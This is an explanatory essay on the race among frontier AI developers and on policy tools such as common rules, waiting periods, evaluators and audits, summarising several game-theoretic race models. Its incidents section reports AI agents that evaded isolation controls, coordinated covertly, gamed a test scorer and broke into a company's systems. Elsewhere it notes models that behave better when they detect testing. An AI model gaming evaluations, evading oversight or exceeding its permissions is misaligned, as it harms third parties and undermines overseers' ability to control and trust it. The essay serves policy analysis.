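# How policy can make the first developers of very capable AI more careful

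## The developers, the race and the choices open to policy

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026 there are only a few, and the leading ones are companies. They are racing to build the first AI systems that match or exceed human experts and can do much of the work of building their own successors. Arriving first brings rewards, which a developer risks losing if it spends time on safety. Governments, courts, customers, employees and the public can all try to influence which developer arrives first and how carefully it works on the way.

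### Who the developers are

Three American companies make the strongest models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google makes Gemini through its Google DeepMind laboratory. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX) fell behind, then spent billions on staff, infrastructure and acquisitions to catch up. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Some developers, including Z.ai, release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model.

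The list is short partly because the work is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A government that wants to influence the race therefore has few firms to deal with, and the top three are subject to US law.

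Which of the three is ahead depends on the week and the test. Linford's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in late October on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. But GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on another benchmark, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues built from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

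### Leads, internal deployment and recursive self-improvement

A lead is the time by which one developer's best system is ahead of a rival's. If one company's model reaches a certain test score in January and a rival's reaches it in May, the first company has a four-month lead.

Public benchmark scores are a poor guide to how far one AI developer is ahead of another. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent pace, a five-point gain takes about four months. Yet OpenAI released its next model eight days after Anthropic's release, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts the two companies' best public models level at about 174. OpenAI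 cannot have done four months' work in eight days, so it must have had the stronger model, or most of it, before then.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for AI research, before or without public release. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, its engineers use it from April to write code for the next one, and customers get it in July. For three months, the company uses a model that nobody outside can examine. OpenAI has published a chart of its models' error in predicting the next word of a text. Parekh reads the errors as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI has not released. By this measure, the unreleased model's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest public model, is larger than GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over its predecessor.

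Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, with less and less human work in each round. If a team needs twelve months to build its first model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next, the team builds three generations in 21 months instead of 36. The halving might not continue, because each generation may need harder ideas or more chips, and experiments take time to run however quickly an AI system designs them.

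Some of this is already happening, though nobody has shown how much it speeds up development. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, has a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model above that threshold that OpenAI has released, according to the safety document that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, but heavy use of the tools doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has more direct evidence. Business Standard reports that METR found Anthropic's systems improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR named AI help in development as one cause.

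### Why the first very capable systems get special attention

The developer of the first system with a new ability has little experience to go on. In an essay that Parekh summarises, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how fluent conversation, useful coding and later expert hacking appeared as the models' predictions improved, though no one knew in advance when each would come. Tests are an imperfect guide because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. OpenAI reports in its safety document that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of telling the difference than GPT-6 Astra did. Business Standard notes that there is also no common method for deciding whether a model is safe enough to help train its successor.

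That last gap matters because the first systems may help build their successors. If a developer lets a model write the code, tests and monitoring for the next model, an unnoticed fault can carry over. For instance, a model that tends to cheat on tests would be a poor choice for writing them. Such faults are easiest to correct in the first generation, while people still do enough of the work to notice them.

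The owner might also gain a lasting advantage. Suppose a developer with a four-month lead obtains a system that doubles the speed of its research. In the four months before its rival has the same system, the leader makes eight months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes four. The leader is still four months ahead in time, but the gap in capability has doubled. If the next system speeds up research again, the gap widens again. The owner might use this gap to gain money, political influence or control over later developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about the danger that AI could concentrate power in a few organisations or governments.

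Sceptics expect capability to arrive gradually, with several developers reaching each level at nearly the same time and no single one mattering so much. Model rankings give this view good support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from a site where people vote between the answers of two models. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points. xAI and Google were eight and nine points behind it, OpenAI was 22 behind, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were 54 and 79 behind. By the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its model about 53 times in 100, compared with about 61 times in 100 against DeepSeek's.

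High scores also do not yet mean that AI can replace researchers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tested the two November models, which fell short of the standard for an employee too. If AI systems remain helpers, self-improvement will be slow, and a government can write rules for AI much as it does for other products, adjusting them as problems appear.

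The sceptical case has two weaknesses. First, public rankings leave out the models that developers keep for themselves, which are the ones that would matter in a period of self-improvement. Second, progress has been less even than "gradual" suggests. On Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, the company's prediction score improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years together. The chart exaggerates the jump, though, because it leaves out the gains from letting models reason at length before they answer. Epoch's index, which counts those gains, kept rising through those years. The two camps disagree mainly about how much AI help speeds up AI research. If the effect is small, the companies will probably go on overtaking one another every few weeks. If it is large, a lead that looks trivial in November could be hard to close by the following summer.

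### The incidents of 2026

The argument about first systems was mostly theoretical until July 2026. OpenAI was then testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs in which a model acts on a computer without a person directing each step. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to cut them off from the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many had tasks with no solution. METR concluded that the attack grew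 out of a joint effort to fool the test's automatic scorer, and that the agents broke in mainly to find clues to how the scorer worked.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named its own models five days later. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI also admits that it had not applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. METR's separate inquiry did not check OpenAI's account. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading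 to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and a political response soon followed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Members of Congress were asking their leaders to stay in session and act. The break-in was not the only cause. Berkowitz points to unpopular data centres, public fear of catastrophe and an election seven weeks away. Later that month another OpenAI model got past security controls and reached the internet without permission, and the company paused much of its training and testing.

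### Two questions for policy, and where it can act

Policy towards the race has to address both who builds the first very capable systems and what constraints they work under. A ban on selling advanced chips to a country may take a developer out of the race, but it does nothing to make the remaining developers more careful. A duty to test every model for dangerous abilities constrains developers, and may leave their order in the race unchanged if it binds them all equally.

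The answers affect each other when a rule binds only some developers. Amodei, whom Berkowitz quotes, accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because they would lose their lead if they slowed further. The shift of development from developers bound by a rule to those who are not is called displacement. Displacement is also why the companies distinguish restraint, in which one developer goes slower or holds a model back for safety, from a common rule, which limits every competing developer at once. OpenAI has asked for common standards so that companies that test their systems for longer do not lose out to faster rivals.

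Policy can act at five points in the life of a model.

| Point | What the developer is doing | Instruments that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Gathering chips, money and staff | Control of chip sales, licensing of large training runs, limits on how many developers there are |
| During training | Giving the model its abilities | Embedded evaluators, security requirements, a duty to stop at set danger levels |
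| Internal use | Using the model in its own research | Waiting periods, embedded evaluators, risk assessments that cover internal deployment |
| Release | Giving customers access | Tests by outside bodies, licensing of releases, conditions set by large buyers |
| After harm | Answering for damage | Incident reports, liability, insurance |

Licensing requires a developer to get government approval before training, using or releasing a model. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which the developer may not use a new model to develop the next one. External evaluators are people or bodies outside the developer that test its models or audit its safeguards. They are "embedded" if they work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff. Pressure from employees and the public has no row of its own because they can apply it at any point if they know what is going on.

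Most of what governments have adopted or planned is in the lower part of the table. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release and a proposal by Hassabis for a standards body that would test models across the industry. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, test their models by attacking them, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Business Standard points out that none of these laws limits how fast models may improve themselves. The closest thing to such a limit is an experiment Anthropic announced on 30 November, in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the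 frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

An early check has to rely on forecasts, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A late check has more evidence, but it can miss harm that happens inside the company or starts there. The main model behind the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a check at release would not have covered it.

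## Why competing developers take less care

If being first is valuable enough, each developer may cut its testing short even though all of them would prefer a slower race. Leaders of two AI companies have described the problem this way. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

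Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races. These models are useful for working out when developers gain from being careless and what would remove that gain, but they cannot predict what a particular company will do.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

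A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If another team wins and succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus "enmity", which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The result then depends on the best two teams and on the gap in capability between them. This gap is the leader's lead, although here it is a number on the same scale as safety rather than a length of time. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

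1. The leader chooses a safety level. To overtake, the second team must accept a level that is lower by more than the lead.
2. If the second team overtakes, its payoff is its own chance of success, which is just under the leader's safety level minus the lead.
3. If the second team stays behind, its payoff is the leader's chance of success multiplied by 1 minus enmity.
4. Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking if the leader's safety level multiplied by enmity is no larger than the lead.

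The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Its safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The second team would have to drop its safety level to 0.2 to catch up, which gives it a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by staying behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. It would do so because its payoff would also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind.

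With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can take full precautions. In this model, a leader takes less care when a rival is close behind. That is worrying for the present race, in which OpenAI and Anthropic released their best public models eight days apart.

### More teams and more information

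Leads are larger when the teams differ more in capability. Armstrong and colleagues model this by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. If the maximum is high, the most capable team usually wins, and a team gains little by dropping its precautions. If the maximum is close to 0, winning depends on taking fewer precautions than the other teams, so no team takes any.

The table gives the chance of disaster for three states of knowledge, using their formulas with a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 1.

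| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams raises the risk here because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between first and second is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Merging teams would lower the risk, and so would anything that reduces enmity between them, such as joint projects or shared discoveries.

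More surprisingly, teams can become less careful when they know each other's strength. A team that knows nothing about anyone's strength has to guess how often a small cut in safety would change the winner. With two teams, that happens too rarely to justify the extra danger, so both take full precautions. If they know each other's strength, they can tell when the race is close, and the leader of a close race cuts its safety level.

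There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. When enmity and the range of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

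Armstrong and colleagues present this as a simple model, and it leaves out a good deal. Each team in it chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real developer can see what its rivals release, hire more safety staff, or stop when an AI system alarms it. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but the break-in at Hugging Face did harm before anyone had won. The model also assumes that every cut in safety makes a team faster, which isn't true of dropping a precaution that takes no time.

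### Gan's estimate of what racing costs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets developers choose how fast to work and calculates the resulting risk. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

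In this model, knowledge from safety research accumulates, and a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer knows more by the time it reaches the most dangerous stage, but it also spends more months running AI models that are already dangerous. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the time spent exposed to danger, and they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

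A catastrophe wipes out every developer's stake, whichever of them causes it. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a base value and one of them wins a prize for commercial leadership. A developer's payoff is:

chance that nobody causes a catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (base value + prize × chance of winning it)

Gan sets the prize at three times one developer's base value, so with three developers the prize is half the total value at stake. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive at the same time.

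The central question is what would persuade a developer to wait one more month. Gan measures the benefit of waiting as the fall in cumulative hazard if the whole industry waited. (Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk added up over time. A risk of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means a probability of about 11%.) A developer in a race of three requires a fall of about 8.3% before it will wait, and this "hurdle" has three parts:

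- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because income that arrives a month later is worth slightly less.
- Uncounted hazard adds 0.50%. If one developer waits alone, only its own third of the industry's hazard falls. The benefit has to be three times as large to cover the same cost, which turns 0.25% into 0.75%.
- The contest adds 7.5%. Waiting alone also makes the rivals likelier to win the prize, which costs the developer about 2.5% of its expected payoff. It gets only a third of the benefit here too, so the benefit must again be three times as large.

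A rule that binds every developer removes the second and third parts. Because they all wait together, the delay reduces the hazard from all of them and puts none of them behind. The industry as a whole would accept a month's delay in exchange for a 0.25% fall in the hazard, while a racing developer requires a fall 33 times as large.

| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
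|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row is close to a halt. Capability research continues on a very small share of the computing power, and the takeoff still finishes in under six years only because the total supply of computing doubles every six months. Small cuts achieve little for the same reason. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. A government that could hold developers back for only a year would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

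The last two rows suggest that the number of developers matters a great deal. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors also found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Gan's figures divide a fixed amount of hazard among the developers, however many there are. If each additional developer instead adds its own hazard, each may choose to go slower as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

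Developers race because they are competing for a prize and because they ignore some of the hazard their own research adds. These two causes multiply each other, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger will overvalue every reason to hurry. The contest's apparent share of the racing therefore depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between a 75% and a 6% chance of catastrophe. If each developer first has to count all the hazard its research adds, the chance drops to 33% with the contest still running, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

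### Restraint, safety budgets and the White House Accord

Gan also tests what happens when only one of the three developers holds back. This lowers the risk, but most of the danger comes from the other two. If one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A milder cut by one developer, to 10% of its computing, lowers the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made the same cut.

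If the prize is less than three times the base value, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up. Developers would not keep a voluntary promise to go at the common pace, because each could gain by breaking it.

Requiring more safety research lowers the risk less than one might expect, because developers respond by racing faster. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%. Better-protected developers gain less from waiting, so they would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing and leave none for customers. Under a common rule, the same safety budget would bring the risk down to 4.1%. Faster racing also cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain from making each hour of safety research more productive.

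These results are relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

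Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. Better audits could make companies do more for safety, but then the results for larger safety budgets apply. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed. An agreement that covered speed would face another difficulty, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

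The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. It treats safety research as a quantity, so its results leave out the benefit of an auditor finding a serious fault and having it repaired. The accord may therefore be worth more than Gan's figures imply, although not as a way to slow development.

### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, because rivals would learn of each discovery right away. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would have to weigh all of the added danger instead of a third of it.

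Real publication falls well short of this. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start in the meantime, and one that withholds some findings still has a reason to hurry with those. Published findings also reach foreign developers, which the model leaves out. Releasing a model's weights is only a small step toward full publication, because the weights do not show how the developer produced them, and the developer may already be using its next model internally.

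### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The number of companies and the estimate that strict safety checks would reduce the risk to 40% come from the same scenario. Other inputs, including the size of the prize, are Gan's own assumptions. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend exactly 50% of their computing on research. The 7.5% for the contest is therefore the remainder after subtracting the 0.75% due to discounting and uncounted hazard. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and reports checking all the output.

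Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Racing developers require a benefit from waiting 6.9 times as large as the industry does, down from 33 times. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, down from 65%, so the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause.

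For some inputs the calibration fails, which means that no strength of contest would make developers choose 50%. This happens in four cases:

- the takeoff takes less than about 13 months;
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- strict safety checks leave a risk above about 49%;
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable models in use rather than from training new ones.

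The race can continue despite a failure of this kind. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength but shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, developers put 95% of their computing into research, the most the model allows. Each month is more dangerous in a short takeoff, and rushing has the advantage of ending the takeoff sooner.

The limit of 11.8% is the most important of the four, because the median estimates of the risk in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't cover a takeoff at full speed, which ought to be riskier than AI development in general. But if the risk is 10%, a month's delay is worth 0.63% at the assumed racing speed, less than the 0.75% that developers require even without a prize. Discounting the future and ignoring two-thirds of the danger would be enough to make them race past 50%. The industry as a whole requires only 0.25%, so it would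 still want to go slower.

The common rule in the model is also not the best rule for the public, because it maximises the developers' joint profits. Those profits don't include the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, or what customers lose while they wait for better models. Counting the first would make the ideal pace slower than Gan's, and counting the second would make it faster. So Gan's paper is good evidence that one developer's restraint and a common rule can have very different effects, but much weaker evidence for any particular number of months.

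### Pacing when rivals can hide their progress

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a speed and keeps to it. In practice, a developer can watch its rivals and respond, which may make cooperation possible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms could develop AI if they raced. There is no danger while the more advanced AI stays within the limits of that knowledge. Once it passes them, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk grows the further ahead the AI gets.

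"Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does. Whether two selfish firms will pace depends on how dangerous racing is. In one worked example, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The results fall into three ranges:

| Risk from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race, because the growth in profits is worth the danger |
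| Between 0.5 and 1 | They may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | They can pace, and racing at all times no longer makes sense for either |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. With a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the beginning. Both firms keep pacing if each expects the other to pace and to start racing as soon as it sees a breach.

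That threat works only if the rival can see a breach. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm develops a model and when its rival can see it. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unnoticed throughout the delay. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of racing speed, the cheating firm gains three months' worth of full-speed development before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead. When the risk is low, pacing is impossible however short the delay. In the middle range of risk, it is possible only if the delay is short enough, and when the risk is high, it can survive any delay.

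This applies directly to internal deployment, since a rival has little way of knowing how long a developer has had an unreleased model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could help by reporting on models before their release. The auditors that the White House Accord requires could do the same, but the companies do not have to publish the auditors' findings.

The model is probably too optimistic because it assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so a developer that keeps its lead secret can also be hiding a danger.

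In *Racing to Ruin*, the same two economists model firms that can stop but cannot restart. Both firms may race until disaster is certain if each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, or strongly suspects that the other never will. When trust is moderate, however, better monitoring can discourage firms from stopping early, because a firm that will soon hear of its rival's decision may prefer to wait and let the rival stop first. Only a further improvement in monitoring makes early stopping stable again.

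Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that information increases risk, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it mostly reduces risk. The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, to which nobody can respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how their rivals are behaving and can change course. Publishing scores that show how close the race is could therefore make it more dangerous, while evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit could make it safer. An evaluator's report might well contain both kinds of information.

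### An experiment with people

All these models assume that developers calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed how 338 people behaved in a simple race, which they played in pairs. In each round a player chose "safe" development, which moved them forward one step, or "unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

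The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. In their fullest analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds that a player would choose "unsafe" in the next round by about 1.8. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the statistical support for this was borderline and disappeared in one version of the analysis.

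These patterns fit the idea that a close rival makes a developer less careful, but they are only suggestive, since the researchers found them after the planned tests had failed. The players also risked a personal setback rather than a catastrophe for everyone, and they were not running companies with boards, safety staff and customers.

### Does safety sell?

The main objection to this argument is that if buyers prefer safe models, a careful developer will gain business, and competition will encourage caution. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told an audience at Stanford's business school that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Fortune titled a section of a profile of her brother Dario "Safety leads to sales".

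Anthropic's reputation for safety has clearly not kept it from competing. According to Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs*, by mid-2025 its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to more than $4 billion in a little over half a year, and businesses supplied 80% of it. The company went on testing its products for safety when competitors were about to release theirs. By November 2026 it also had the highest-ranked public model.

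But one company's success doesn't show that safety caused it. Mint also reports that Claude 4 was popular with programmers and that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was growing fast. Customers may have bought the models for their coding ability. A fair test would compare two equally capable models that differed only in safety.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses economic theory to study how much safety a market would pay for. Suppose several competing travel agencies use the same company's model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will therefore pay for a safer model, and competition makes them spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The company that built the model benefits too, because it can charge a higher fee. But it has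 to bargain over the fee with each agency, so it gets only part of what its safety work is worth and may invest too little.

In Tsoy's model, safety attracts customers, up to a point. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and expressly leaves out catastrophic risks. This omission matters because buyers have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers than for protecting themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the victim was another company, and the fault lay in a test that OpenAI's customers never saw.

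The claim is weakest on speed, as Anthropic's own leaders acknowledge. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that it was uncomfortable to make customers wait for a model until other organisations had repaired the security flaws it could exploit, as Anthropic had recently done with its most capable model. Dario Amodei has said that safety work makes the company's "incredible amount of commercial pressure" harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). Safeguards also turn away some paying customers. Anthropic admits in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), quoted in Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, that its protections sometimes block legitimate researchers and security teams. Checking who they are can take days or weeks.

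A company may also have a reputation for safety without behaving safely. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. And *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) draws on the experience of airlines to argue that a company that keeps warning about its own product may frighten buyers away.

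Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much customer demand for safety would be needed to offset a delay. It cannot settle the question, because it leaves out income from customers during the takeoff. In its main scenario, each month of head start raises a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by about 8%. A month of extra testing would make up for the lost time only if the safer model improved the developer's odds by as much. That seems possible if the testing catches a fault that would embarrass the customers who use the model. It seems much less likely if the month is spent checking whether a model that no customer has seen is safe enough to help build the next one.

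## Pressure from staff and the public, and promises of restraint

Besides customers, a developer needs engineers who could work elsewhere, investors who will pay for chips, and politicians who will leave it alone. If enough of them object to how it builds AI, the developer may slow down or take more precautions even if no law requires it. Under this kind of pressure, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and delays in the second half of 2026. Most were short, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its strongest promise in February.

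### From bad news to a change of course

Pressure works in three steps:

1. People outside the management learn of a danger, for instance because an employee speaks up or a victim reports a break-in.
2. The news costs the developer something. Staff leave, customers go elsewhere, or politicians threaten new rules.
3. The managers change course because carrying on would cost them more.

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, and OpenAI then said its own models were the attackers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the attack contributed to a resignation at Anthropic that caught lawmakers' attention. The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had also worked at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving AI, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).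 Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by 11 September Altman had told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow.

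This sequence fits the three steps, but it doesn't prove that pressure caused the promises. Business Standard notes that Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, before the break-in. Both men also knew what their unreleased models could do, which may have worried them more than a resignation did.

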